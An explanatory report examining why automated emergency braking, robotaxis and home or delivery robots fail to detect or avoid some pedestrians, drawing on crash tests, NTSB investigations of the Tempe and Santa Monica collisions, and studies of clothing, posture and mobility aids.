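| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |
| Subaru Forester | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subaru Forester | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| Subaru Forester | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

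The reflective strips had the clearest effect. At 20 lux, the Mazda slowed by 84% for a dummy in plain black clothes, but it didn't slow at all when the same clothes had strips. The Honda didn't slow for the dummy with strips at any light level. On an unlit road, though, it didn't slow for any of the four outfits, so the strips can't have made it any worse there.

The Subaru hit the dummy in only one of its 53 runs, which shows that a production car can avoid a pedestrian in this clothing. The Honda hit it in 84% of its runs and the Mazda in 88%.

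Each percentage in the table comes from only about four runs, and Kidd and Spivey did no significance tests, so small differences mean little. The Honda did better with white clothing at 10 lux than at 20, but that may be chance. The zeros are more convincing because they recur at all three light levels.

The Honda had earned an "advanced" rating in IIHS's night-time test, in which the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. Kidd and Spivey warn that using standard dummies may encourage carmakers to design systems too narrowly, and recommend that testing organisations add other outfits.

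### High-visibility work clothing

Road workers usually wear reflective strips on bright orange or yellow clothing, a combination the IIHS test did not include. The American motoring organisation AAA tested a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material in *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025). The outfit met Class 3 of the US standard for such clothing. Four cars drove at 25 mph towards an adult dummy crossing the road. At night they used low beams, with no street lighting. The table shows how often each car avoided the dummy at night.

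| Car | Standard clothing | High-visibility clothing |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 Honda Accord | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 2025 Toyota Camry | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 2025 Chevrolet Malibu | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 2025 Tesla Model 3 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| All four | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

High-visibility clothing made little difference on average. The Malibu did better with it, but the Accord did worse. The Accord braked in three of the five runs with standard clothing, but gave no warning and did not brake in any run with high-visibility clothing.

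Five runs per outfit are too few to be sure that the clothing caused this. If clothing had no effect, all three runs with braking would still fall in the standard-clothing group about one time in 12. The IIHS result, in which a different Honda model never slowed for a reflective jacket, makes chance a less likely explanation.

In daylight, high-visibility clothing did not make the cars worse at avoiding the dummy. The Accord, Camry and Malibu avoided it every time, whichever outfit it wore. The Tesla avoided it in three runs with standard clothing and four with high-visibility clothing.

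These systems are changing quickly. When AAA ran the same night-time test in 2019 on earlier versions of the four cars, none braked or gave a warning in any run.

### Why drivers and cameras can respond differently

Reflective material sends light back towards its source, so it looks bright to a driver just behind the headlights. Strips on the joints also help the driver see that the bright object is a person, because people can recognise someone walking from just a few moving points at the wrists, knees and ankles, an ability called biological motion perception.

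Software that looks for people in one image at a time can't use that movement. In a single night-time image, the strips may look like separate bright bars, with the body between them too dark to see. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the systems may have picked up a segmented form instead of a complete human one.

The Honda's response to white clothing under street lights fits this explanation, since plain white clothing shows the whole outline. Its failure with the reflective jacket fits less well. The jacket lit up the whole upper body and left only the legs dark, which might have been enough to hide the person's shape, but AAA's outfit included high-visibility trousers and the Accord still did not respond. The reflected headlights may instead have overexposed part of the camera's image.

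The tests don't show whether the software failed to detect the dummy, because they measured only how the cars behaved. A system might have detected it but with too little confidence to justify braking. Radar evidently wasn't enough to prevent the failures. Two of the three SUVs in the IIHS test had radar as well as cameras, so at least one of the two that failed to brake for the dummy in reflective strips had it. Neither test included a robotaxi, and the results may not apply to cars with lidar.

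The clothing in these tests was meant to make people easier to see. *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling* (2023) showed that people can also design clothing that keeps detectors from detecting the wearer.

### Posture and hidden legs

A person's outline also changes with posture. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detectors more often miss people whose legs are together, whose elbows are straight or who are seen from the side. Detectors missed people with straight elbows more often than people with a bent elbow, even though about 75% of the people in the images had straight elbows. They missed people seen from behind least often, even though this was the least common of the three viewing angles. Rarity therefore does not explain the pattern well. The detectors were trained on other image collections, where the proportions may differ,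 but it seems more likely that some outlines are more distinctive. For example, few lamp posts or signs have the shape of a person standing with legs apart. Size does not explain the pattern either, since the average gaps in miss rate changed by less than 1.5 points when the team left out people under 110 pixels tall.

Hidden joints had larger effects. In the audit, the miss rate rose 21 points when a hip, knee or ankle was out of view, and 12 points when a shoulder, elbow or wrist was. These figures can't be added, because a parked car that hides someone's ankle usually hides the knee as well, but they suggest that detectors depend heavily on seeing legs. The effects of hidden joints persisted among people more than 110 pixels tall in the image.

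### Long robes and inflatable suits

The posture results suggest that a long robe could make its wearer harder to detect, although the audit had no clothing labels. A robe hides the knees and gives the lower body a single outline, like legs held together. It would probably reduce detection less than a parked car that hides the legs, because the robe still shows where the body is and how far down it reaches. The 21-point figure is therefore a poor estimate for robes. Any effect would not be limited to Halloween costumes, since many people wear abayas, cassocks or long coats every day.

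An inflatable suit can hide the neck, waist and most of the joints, and make the wearer much wider. Lidar should still detect a large object, so misclassification seems more likely than a complete miss. A small child in a bulky costume could be harder to detect, because the child is both small and unusually shaped.

Anyone testing detectors on people in costumes should decide in advance what counts as detecting the person. A detector might draw a box around only the legs below a dinosaur suit, and that box could fail the usual 50% overlap test even though the car should stop for it.

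### People who crouch or lie down

Detectors learn mainly from images of upright people. *HitoMi-Cam* (Ono, 2025) cites an estimate that about 85% of the people in the MS COCO training images are upright.

Ono also tested seven ordinary detectors on 300 images of one person moving quickly through extreme postures. The largest, YOLOv5x, had an average precision of 97.6, almost the same as its 97.8 in ordinary scenes. A much lighter detector, MobileNet-V1, fell from 68.8 to 45.9. This suggests a good detector can handle some unusual postures well, although the two sets of images also differed in other ways and the test did not involve traffic.

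Another of Ono's tests simulated search and rescue using images of empty clothes laid on the ground. Ono's system, which recognises clothing by the way it reflects light at different wavelengths, scored 93.5, while the best ordinary detector scored 53.8. But a detector is right not to mark an empty shirt as a person, so we can learn little from the test about how well detectors find people lying down.

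Researchers have collected images of real people in these postures. *Expecting the Unexpected* (2017) gathered 951 images of unusual pedestrians, including people tripping and children running in the road. The farm vehicle dataset introduced in *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (2017) includes people falling into the vehicle's path and a mannequin already lying there. *PPD* (2023), a dataset for automated parking, covers people sitting, squatting or bending over, and puts people lying down in a separate group because they are the most dangerous cases.

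A person lying down also appears very short in a camera image. Suppose someone lying across a lane is 0.3 metres high. A camera that shows a standing 1.75-metre adult as 50 pixels tall at 70 metres would show this person as 50 pixels tall only at about 12 metres. A car travelling at 25 mph, braking within the limits Uber used in Tempe, would need at least 13 metres to stop. An audit that leaves out everyone under 50 pixels tall would therefore exclude this person at every distance from which the car could still stop in time.

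A better test would set its cut-off by distance instead. It could use a dummy lying both along the lane and across it, because the two positions look very different on camera. It should also include a crouching dummy, since people crouch to tie a shoelace or pick something up far more often than they lie in the road.

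## How a detection error becomes a collision on the road

A self-driving car captures many images of each child it meets, and it can often stop in time even if it detects the child late. A detector that misses 26% of the children in a set of photographs therefore does not make a car hit 26% of the children it meets. But a car can still hit a person after detecting them, as Uber's test car did in Tempe and a Waymo robotaxi did in Santa Monica. A Cruise car also hit a child-sized dummy that it had detected.

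### From one image to a whole encounter

Faster R-CNN, one of the detectors that Li and colleagues audited, missed about 26% of children and 5% of adults in single images. Such a detector is more likely to miss the same child five times in a row if its misses tend to persist from one image to the next than if they are independent. The table shows three invented cases with the same single-image miss rates.

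| Pattern of misses | Children missed in all five images | Adults missed in all five images | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every miss is independent | 0.12% | 0.00003% | 3,800 |
| The detector never finds 1 child in 100 or 1 adult in 500, and its other misses are independent | 1.1% | 0.2% | 5.5 |
| The detector misses the same people every time | 26% | 5% | 5.2 |

If misses are independent, the chance of missing a child five times is 0.26⁵. The ratio between the groups' miss rates is also raised to the fifth power, which magnifies rounding errors. Faster R-CNN's exact miss rates give a final ratio of about 3,000, while the rounded rates give 3,800.

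The middle case is probably more realistic than either extreme, because a passing shadow disappears within a fraction of a second but a child stays small. The detector never finds about nine in ten of the children it misses in all five images, so fifty images would help barely more than five.

An auditor needs video to find out which case applies, and should record both the share of frames in which the detector missed each person and the longest unbroken run of misses for that person.

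Misses can also delay the car's response to a person it does eventually detect. Many trackers start following an object only after several detections, so that the car doesn't react to every false one. Suppose a tracker needs three detections in a row, the camera takes ten images a second and misses are independent. The tracker would start following an adult after 3.3 images on average and a child after 5.6. The difference is 0.23 seconds, and a car at 25 mph travels 2.6 metres in that time.

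### How far the car travels before it stops

Those 2.6 metres matter only if the car has no room to spare. The room it needs is:

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking)

The delay runs from when the person comes into view until the brakes take hold. The table uses a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking of 7 metres per second squared, a hard stop and the most braking that Uber allowed its software in Tempe. The last column adds another 0.3 seconds, the time lost if the detector misses the person in three images in a row.

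| Speed | Stopping distance | Stopping distance if detection is 0.3 seconds late |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | 2.8 m | 4.1 m |
| 17 mph | 6.4 m | 8.7 m |
| 25 mph | 12.3 m | 15.6 m |

If a person steps out 12.3 metres ahead of a car travelling at 25 mph, the car can just stop in time. If it detects them 0.3 seconds late, it is still going about 15 mph when it hits them, because a braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres.

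Driving more slowly helps because the car covers less ground during the delay and its braking distance falls with the square of its speed. A car at 10 mph that detects someone late still stops in a third of the distance needed by a car at 25 mph that detects them immediately.

Many of the misses in the audits would therefore be harmless on a slow street. A car at 25 mph that overlooks a child 60 metres away has more than four seconds to detect the child before it must brake. At 45 mph the car needs about 35 metres to brake, which leaves it much less time to correct a miss. Misses are dangerous when they last until the car is close, or when the person comes into view only at close range.

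### Tempe: detected, but not understood

The car in Tempe had plenty of room to stop when it first detected the woman pushing her bicycle. The NTSB, the federal safety board that investigated the 2018 crash, reconstructed how the software labelled her and the path it predicted for her. The distances below are estimates based on the speeds the board published.

| Seconds before impact | Distance left | Label | Predicted path |
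|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 110 m | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 100 m | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 80 m | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 74 m | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 to 51 m | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 50 m | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 48 m | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 28 m | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
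| 1.2 | 22 m | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Within the limits Uber had set on braking, the car needed about 41 metres to stop, so it had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact. By then the software had been detecting an object for more than three seconds. An audit that accepted any detection of the woman, whatever its label, would have scored the detector well on these images, while one that required the label "person" would have counted a miss every time. Neither audit would have shown that the software kept discarding her earlier positions.

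The car could also have stopped in a shorter distance with the same detector. Uber limited both how hard the car could brake and how quickly braking could build up, so the car took 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. After the crash, Uber allowed braking to build up four times as fast, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation. That change alone would cut the stopping distance from about 41 metres to about 31.

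By 1.2 seconds before impact, a collision was hard to avoid, but braking could still have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 19. This estimate assumes a 0.3-second delay, then braking at about 9 metres per second squared, the rate police estimated the SUV could reach on that road.

Hard braking might also have given her time to get out of the way. She was walking from the car's left to its right, and the damage was slightly right of centre, so she had already passed the middle of the car. In most of Volvo's simulations of its factory emergency braking, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear.

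The NTSB found that the software never labelled her a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, and Uber's design did not allow for people who do that. Such crossings were easy to foresee. The median had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, and a count three months later recorded 66 pedestrians along that stretch of road in a day, although a nearby musical event had probably raised the number. Uber's test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, but that did not make up for failing to decide what the car should do when someone crossed mid-block.

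Uber later ran the sensor data from the crash through its revised software and reported that the new version correctly classified the woman at 88 metres and would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is encouraging because the data came from the real event, but engineers can more easily make software handle a crash they have already studied than one they have not foreseen.

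Uber also removed the one-second delay before emergency braking and told investigators that false alarms had not increased. But at the time it was testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph, so this is weak evidence about faster and busier roads.

### Cruise's documents on children

A wrong label can also matter when the software has correctly identified something as a person. In November 2023, The Intercept reported on internal documents from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. California had recently suspended Cruise's driverless service after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, which was a separate failure.

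According to Gizmodo, Cruise staff had written that the company's cars "may not exercise additional care around children". They attributed this partly to the lack of software that could reliably tell children from other people. They also wrote that the cars had encountered few children, which left very few events for estimating the risk.

Cruise replied that its software had detected the children and only failed to classify them as children. Misclassifying a child is less dangerous than failing to detect one, but Cruise staff had written that the cars needed to distinguish children from adults to be more cautious around them.

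To compensate, Cruise relied on human workers to identify children the software could not. If they were looking at live images, they could have helped a car slow down on a street where children were playing, but they would have been too slow to help with a child who was already running into the road. At 25 mph, a car travels 22 metres in the two seconds that a quick human answer might take.

In one test drive, a Cruise car recognised a child-sized dummy but still hit it with a mirror at 28 mph, according to The Daily Beast's *Cruise Kept Driverless Cars on the Road Despite Issues Detecting Children*. Mirrors stick out from the sides of a car, so it was probably passing the dummy with too little room. Even a near miss at that speed would be dangerous, because a real toddler could step sideways.

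Cruise acknowledged that its software had trouble tracking children at the roadside in simulations, and said it had fixed this during testing. It also said its cars performed better than a human benchmark in critical scenarios involving children. A spokesperson put the risk at one potential collision with a child per 300 million miles, and said that Cruise had since improved on that figure and that its cars had never hit a child on the road.

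Road driving alone could not have confirmed a figure that low. When a fleet has had no collisions of a given kind, dividing three by the number of miles driven gives an approximate upper limit on the rate, with 95% confidence. A company would need to drive about 900 million miles without hitting a child to show that the rate was below one per 300 million miles. In October 2025, Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA. At that pace, 900 million miles would take almost nine years.

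Cruise must therefore have relied on a model, and its staff had said they had little data about children to put into one. The estimate might still have been right, but outsiders could not check it.

The rate of collisions with children per mile also depends on how many children the cars encounter. A fleet that drives mostly late at night will rarely hit a child, even if its software is bad at avoiding them. Collisions per thousand encounters with children would be a better measure of how safely the cars behave around them.

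### Santa Monica: a child behind an SUV

At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The car was empty because it had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report, five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane at a stop sign. The girl got out of the fifth vehicle on the side away from the robotaxi, went round the front of that vehicle and crossed quickly behind the Chevrolet Suburban ahead. The robotaxi was travelling at 17 mph and braked, but hit her with the right side of its front. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

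Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its technology detected the child as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV. The car braked hard and slowed to less than 6 mph before it touched her. Santa Monica police said she had entered the road outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard, according to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026).

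If Waymo's account is right, the SUV hid the child, and the detector did not simply miss them. An SUV that tall would have hidden most adults as well, and a better detector could not have seen through it. But the car could have approached the queue more slowly.

#### Would a lower speed have prevented it?

A simple comparison suggests that Waymo's car would have stopped just short of the girl if it had braked in the same way from 15 mph instead of 17. When two cars brake equally hard from those speeds, the faster one is still moving at 8 mph at the point where the slower one stops. Waymo's car had slowed to under 6 mph when it reached the girl, so she was beyond that point.

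This assumes the girl came into view at the same distance. A slower car would have reached the queue a moment later, when she might already have been across or still out of sight. But like the woman in Tempe, she was moving from the car's left to its right and had nearly crossed in front of it, so even slightly more time would have helped.

The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 12 metres earlier. The published facts do not establish that the car was speeding moments before the crash, although Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that it probably was, given how close the school zone was. If the car braked at 7 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.3 seconds, it was about 6 metres from the girl when she came into view, and so about 6 metres past the end of the school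 zone. At ordinary acceleration, a car needs only about 3 metres to go from 15 to 17 mph, so it could have obeyed both limits. Waymo's speed records would show whether it did.

#### The comparison with a human driver

Waymo said that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. Under the same assumptions about distance and braking, that driver would have started braking after 0.6 seconds instead of 0.3. The table makes the same comparison at other speeds, with the girl always coming into view 5.9 metres ahead.

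| Starting speed | Impact speed with a 0.3-second delay (the car) | Impact speed with a 0.6-second delay (an attentive human) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | 10 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 25 mph | 21 mph | 25 mph |

Waymo's comparison covers only the 17 mph row, the speed the car was going. It is a good argument that the car reacted faster than a person would have, and an impact at 6 mph rather than 14 mph probably spared the girl a worse injury. But a human driver who saw a queue of cars outside a school at drop-off time and slowed to 10 mph would have stopped in time, despite reacting more slowly.

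A human could also have driven at 25 mph, which was legal there, and hit her before starting to brake. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco who studies autonomous vehicles, pointed out that Waymo's cars follow the speed limit, while many people in school zones do not. Data on how fast people drive on that street during school drop-off would help show which comparison is fairer.

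#### The regulator's question

Five days after the crash, NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", given that it was near a school at drop-off time and children were present. The agency said it would examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave in and around school zones, whether they obey the speed limits there, and what the car did after the collision.

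The car could have predicted that a child might appear without detecting the girl. It had just stopped outside the school, and the agency noted other children and a crossing guard nearby. The agency's summary described the SUV as double-parked, while the safety board's later account has it waiting in a queue. Either way, children get out of cars that are stopped in a row outside a school.

The safety board's preliminary report, from March 3, 2026, did not determine a probable cause. It also did not give the distance at which the girl first became visible or the time at which the car began to brake, so the table above uses assumptions in their place.

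### Stopping for a school bus, then moving off

Federal agencies are also investigating Waymo's cars for passing stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, and elsewhere. The cars often detected the bus and responded to it at first, and the fault was in the later decision to move. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus would drive on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

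Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 and said it had finished updating their software in November. Riggs told KQED that some of the cases were more complex than reports suggested, and that the fleet should not make the same error twice because a company can send a correction to every car. However, most of the violations happened after the update. On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had fixed the problem, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

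In one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Another, which the NTSB is investigating, involved a bus on a special-needs route. These cases matter for children's safety even when nobody is hurt, but a count of collisions would leave them out.

### What crash data can show about groups

Federal crash reports can't yet show whether self-driving cars hit children, wheelchair users or people with darker skin more often than others, partly because they may not record such details about the person hit. In its report on the Santa Monica collision, available as Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), Waymo refers to the nine-year-old only as a pedestrian, so anyone searching the reports for collisions with children would miss this one.

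Regulators may not have a full list of incidents either. When NHTSA began investigating how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, it wrote that the total number of relevant incidents was unknown. 404 Media's *Feds Have No Idea How Many Times Cruise Driverless Cars Hit Pedestrians* says this is largely because the public has no easy way to report unsafe driving by autonomous vehicles. One of the incidents became known through a Reddit video of a Cruise car accelerating into a crosswalk while two women and two children were crossing.

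There are also too few known collisions to calculate precise rates. The Santa Monica collision was the second time a Waymo car had made contact with a child, according to federal records cited by KQED. Waymo's cars had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver by the following month, so the rate was about one contact per 100 million miles. With two events, the 95% confidence interval runs from about one per 28 million miles to one per 830 million. That range is too wide to show whether Waymo did better or worse than the one per 300 million miles that Cruise had estimated for itself.

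To compare collision rates between groups, a researcher also needs to know how many people from each group the cars encountered. Suppose 5% of the pedestrians a fleet encounters are children. If the cars are twice as likely to hit a child as an adult, children will make up about 9.5% of the people they hit. The researcher would need roughly 220 collisions with pedestrians to have an 80% chance of confirming that difference. Confirming the same difference for wheelchair users would take far more collisions, because they are much rarer.

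Even a well-measured difference in crash rates would not prove that the detector was at fault. Cars might hit children more often because children run out from behind parked vehicles. Crash rates might also be equal despite a real detection gap if parents keep small children away from the road. Crash data can show that a group faces more danger, but investigators have to examine individual crashes, as they did in Tempe, to find out why.

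Companies could learn more from hard braking for pedestrians, which is less serious than hitting them and far more common. A car's logs record when the software first detected each person. A company could compare how often its cars brake hard per thousand encounters with children and with adults, and how much room was left when they did. The logs would omit anyone the software never detected, so reviewers would also need to search a sample of the recorded video for people it had missed.

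## Robots in homes and on sidewalks

A robotaxi mostly has to detect upright people tens of metres away, while a robot vacuum may have to detect a baby's hand 20 centimetres in front of it. Home and sidewalk robots are lighter and slower than cars, so a person they fail to detect is less likely to die. But they work within reach of people and can cause injuries that cars rarely do. A mower can cut off a toe, a heavy robot can crush a child against a wall, a humanoid can fall on someone, and a person can trip over a stationary delivery robot.

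Nobody appears to have published an audit of how often home robots fail to detect infants, older children, adults or people with mobility aids. The evidence comes from a few product tests, crash tests with dummies, manufacturers' specifications and reports of individual accidents.

### The view from the floor

Suppose a robot vacuum's camera sits 10 centimetres above the floor and its view extends 25 degrees above the horizontal. At a distance of half a metre, the top of the picture is only 33 centimetres above the floor, so the camera captures only the feet and shins of a standing adult. At three metres, the picture reaches a height of 1.5 metres and includes most of the adult. The driving audits largely left out partly hidden people, so we can learn little from them about how well a robot would detect the adult at half a metre. Even the hospital robot that Vasquez and colleagues used had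 its camera a metre above the floor, ten times as high as the vacuum's.

Posture and clutter matter more than small size in the home, because at close range even a baby fills much of the picture. A detector trained on upright people may fail to distinguish a crawling infant, someone asleep on a rug or an older person who has fallen from cushions or laundry, especially if a blanket or sofa hides part of the body. Training on photographs of pedestrians won't fix this, and developers can't easily collect pictures of people lying on the floor at home.

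A slow robot can stop in a very short distance, but stopping is not always safe. A delivery robot that stops in the middle of a sidewalk becomes an obstacle, and a two-legged robot may fall if it loses power.

### Robot vacuums

Many robot vacuums can navigate a home without recognising people. They map a room with a laser or camera and detect furniture by bumping into it. They also have downward-facing sensors that, according to the manufacturer Dreame, detect the edge of a stair before a wheel goes over it.

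Two robot vacuum manuals leave it to adults to protect children. *Safety Instructions*, for a Dreame vacuum, tells owners to keep children and pets at a safe distance while the robot is running, and *Safety Information*, for another vacuum, has the same warning. This is hard for parents to do if the vacuum runs on a schedule while they are in another room. Neither manual gives figures for how often the software recognises a child.

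A robot vacuum weighs only a few kilograms, so the more plausible injuries come from tripping over it or getting hair or a finger caught in its brush. Someone asleep on the floor is more exposed to the brush than someone standing.

### Robot lawnmowers

In 2018, the German consumer group Stiftung Warentest tested whether eight robot mowers would stop, using dummy feet and fingers. All eight recognised a standing child as an obstacle, but two drove over the dummy feet of a crawling child, according to The Star (2018).

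This test is the closest to a comparison between groups of people for any home robot, and it shows why a test should include more than one posture. But it is eight years old and covers only eight models, so it doesn't show how current mowers perform. Consumer NZ runs a similar test that puts a fake foot in the mower's path and penalises any machine that keeps moving forward and cutting.

Researchers have studied hedgehogs more thoroughly. *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level* tested 18 robot mowers on dead hedgehogs of four weight classes, each in three positions. Some models could cause serious or fatal injuries, and in some runs the mower did not detect a juvenile hedgehog at all. A hedgehog is only a rough stand-in for a toddler's hand, but both are small, soft and close to the ground.

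Sensors have improved since then. A 2026 paper from the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, says that five models in one test did not reliably avoid hedgehogs, but that newer mowers do much better, especially those that combine cameras with lasers. It also says that Germany has no standard test for this. Makers can therefore advertise a mower as safe for hedgehogs without having passed one.

Lawn mowers injure about 10,000 children a year in the US, and 5% of those children need amputations, according to *Pediatric lawn mower-related injuries and contributing factors for bystander injuries*. About a quarter of the injured children are under five. These figures cover mowers in general, and conventional mowers have larger blades than robot mowers, so the figures are a reason to test robot mowers carefully but can't be used to estimate how many children robots injure.

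The international safety standard for robot mowers, IEC 60335-2-107, requires the blades to stop when someone lifts or tips the machine. This protects a child who picks up a mower, but to protect a child whose foot is in its path, the mower must stop while it is still level. The dummy-foot tests check whether mowers do this.

### Humanoid home robots

Humanoid robots combine a moving body with arms that can reach a child's face. One of the first on sale for homes is NEO. Its maker, 1X, says early access costs $20,000 and that it planned the first home deliveries for 2026. The product page, *NEO Home Robot*, lists NEO as 5 feet 6 inches tall and 66 pounds (30 kilograms). It has two fisheye cameras, whose wide view should help it see people close by.

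1X markets NEO as soft and safe. A polymer lattice cushions its body, and joint covers keep fingers from getting pinched. Merritt (2026) described it in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* as a slow-moving robot that still needs help with its work. But the hardware can move much faster. The specification lists 8.0 metres per second for the hands and 6.2 for running, so NEO will move slowly near a child only if its software limits its speed.

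The specification also lists a score below 250 on the head injury criterion, or HIC, which measures how violently a blow accelerates the head over a few thousandths of a second. *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children* (Paez-Granados and Billard, 2022) reports that the car industry accepts scores up to 500, the level it associates with a 5% chance of serious injury. NEO's specification doesn't state the speed of the blow, which part of the robot struck, or whether the head was an adult's or a child's, so it's unclear whether the score covers the hardest blow NEO could give a child. HIC also doesn't measure chest injuries.

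NEO could also fall on someone. If a rigid pole of NEO's height topples, its top hits the floor at about 7 metres per second. A robot that bends its knees or puts out its arms would land more gently, and the padding would help, but NEO weighs 30 kilograms, about twice as much as a small child. 1X could resolve much of the uncertainty about how badly a fall would hurt a child by dropping NEO onto a child-sized dummy and publishing the results.

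Touch sensors can limit harm after contact begins. NEO's hands have touch sensing and force control, which should help it avoid squeezing too hard, according to *Home robots can already walk* (Vargas, 2026). These features help less when a toddler runs into the robot's knees. A 1X employee can also supervise NEO remotely during scheduled sessions for chores it hasn't learned, and might notice a child that the software missed, but only if the child is in the cameras' view.

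Most competitors are further behind. *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Tuesday Labs, a New York startup, is taking deposits for a two-legged home robot called Voxel, with US deliveries planned for 2028 or later. Voxel will have stereo and wide-field cameras, but it still needs a major hardware redesign, so nobody can yet test the version that families would buy.

### Delivery robots and the people they meet

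Delivery robots typically detect people with some mix of cameras, lidar, radar and ultrasonic sensors. Serve Robotics, which runs them in Los Angeles and Chicago, says it designs and tests its robots to move safely around wheelchairs and other mobility devices. On September 12, 2025, one of its robots collided with Mark Chaney, a disability advocate with cerebral palsy, who was riding a mobility scooter in West Hollywood.

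Chaney's video shows the robot repeatedly swerving into the scooter's path and then braking. Serve said in Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025) that the system for predicting pedestrians' intentions and yielding to them had instead made the robot block the way. The robot then sensed a pedestrian very close by and stopped completely, which Serve considers its fail-safe state. Chaney, who was accelerating to get around the robot, hit it.

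If this account is right, the robot detected Chaney but predicted and responded badly, so a lower miss rate would not have prevented the collision. Serve did not say whether the software had recognised the scooter, so we don't know if it was predicting the movements of someone on foot.

A year earlier, people with mobility disabilities had described this danger. Han, Li and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 of them, most of whom used wheelchairs, for *Co-designing Accessible Public Robots*. Nine doubted that sidewalk robots could navigate around them well, because a mobility aid might make them move differently from people on foot. Three pointed out that a robot stopping to let them pass might stop where their wheelchair was heading. Changing direction in a manual wheelchair takes effort and time.

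The interviewees had watched videos and looked at pictures of robots, so we can't tell from their answers how often robots get in the way. Ten described having to back up, change their route or leave the sidewalk when their path was blocked, and one said a wheelchair can sink into wet grass. All 15 worried about competition for curb cuts, the short ramps between sidewalk and street. Han and colleagues cite a real case in which a robot stopped on a curb cut and kept a wheelchair user from getting off the road.

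They also interviewed eight people who design or study robots and heard that companies often deal with accessibility only after something has gone wrong. Serve promised improvements after the collision with Chaney.

Other reported injuries involve people without mobility aids:

| Place and date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Palo Alto, 2016 | A security robot knocked down a 16-month-old and ran over the child's foot |
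| Tempe, 2023 | A delivery robot reversed into a 73-year-old parking attendant |
| Chicago, 2025 | A man running for a bus tripped over a delivery robot and needed stitches |
| Estonia, 2026 | A delivery robot entered traffic and caused a collision with a bus that injured nine people |

The first case comes from a list of incidents in Failure First's blog post *sidewalk robots vs people who need sidewalks*. It is the only case in the table that involves a toddler, and the robot was there to guard a property rather than deliver food.

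The Tempe case is now a lawsuit against Starship Technologies. The attendant, Trudy Perez, alleges that the robot crossed in front of her and then reversed as she walked behind it. According to KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026), Perez says she suffered a spinal fracture, while the officer at the scene recorded a cut on her arm. Both accounts can be true, because doctors often find a fracture only later. Police wrote that the robot drove away and then reversed a second time. Starship gave them the robot's video, which may help show whether it had any view behind it.

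In Chicago, Serve and the man disagree about whether he was injured. A Serve representative told the Chicago Tribune (2026) that he "simply walked away" with no visible marks, although Serve later processed a claim. A company that counts injuries only from its robots' recordings could easily leave this case out.

*Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) attributes a collision involving a bus in Estonia to a delivery robot that entered traffic. The people on the bus were not in the robot's way, so an audit of how well it detects pedestrians would not have revealed the danger.

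Robots can also block people without touching them. In September 2026, several delivery robots from the company Coco obstructed a sidewalk in Chicago, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026). A runner filmed them. Wheelchair users often can't move into the road to get around robots the way most runners can.

### Protection that doesn't depend on detection

Some safeguards work even when the software fails to detect a person. Many robot mowers have pivoting blades, which fold back into a protective frame when they hit something harder than grass. A pivoting blade may still cut a finger, but it should do less damage than a fixed blade, which stays exposed. The mechanism works as well for a crawling child as for a standing one.

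Contact sensors are cheap and reliable, but they suit only slow machines. A robot vacuum moving at 0.3 metres per second stops within 4 centimetres of touching something if it reacts in 0.05 seconds and then brakes at 2 metres per second squared. With the same reaction time and braking, a delivery robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 64 centimetres, far more than any bumper can compress. The delivery robot therefore has to detect people before it reaches them, or travel more slowly.

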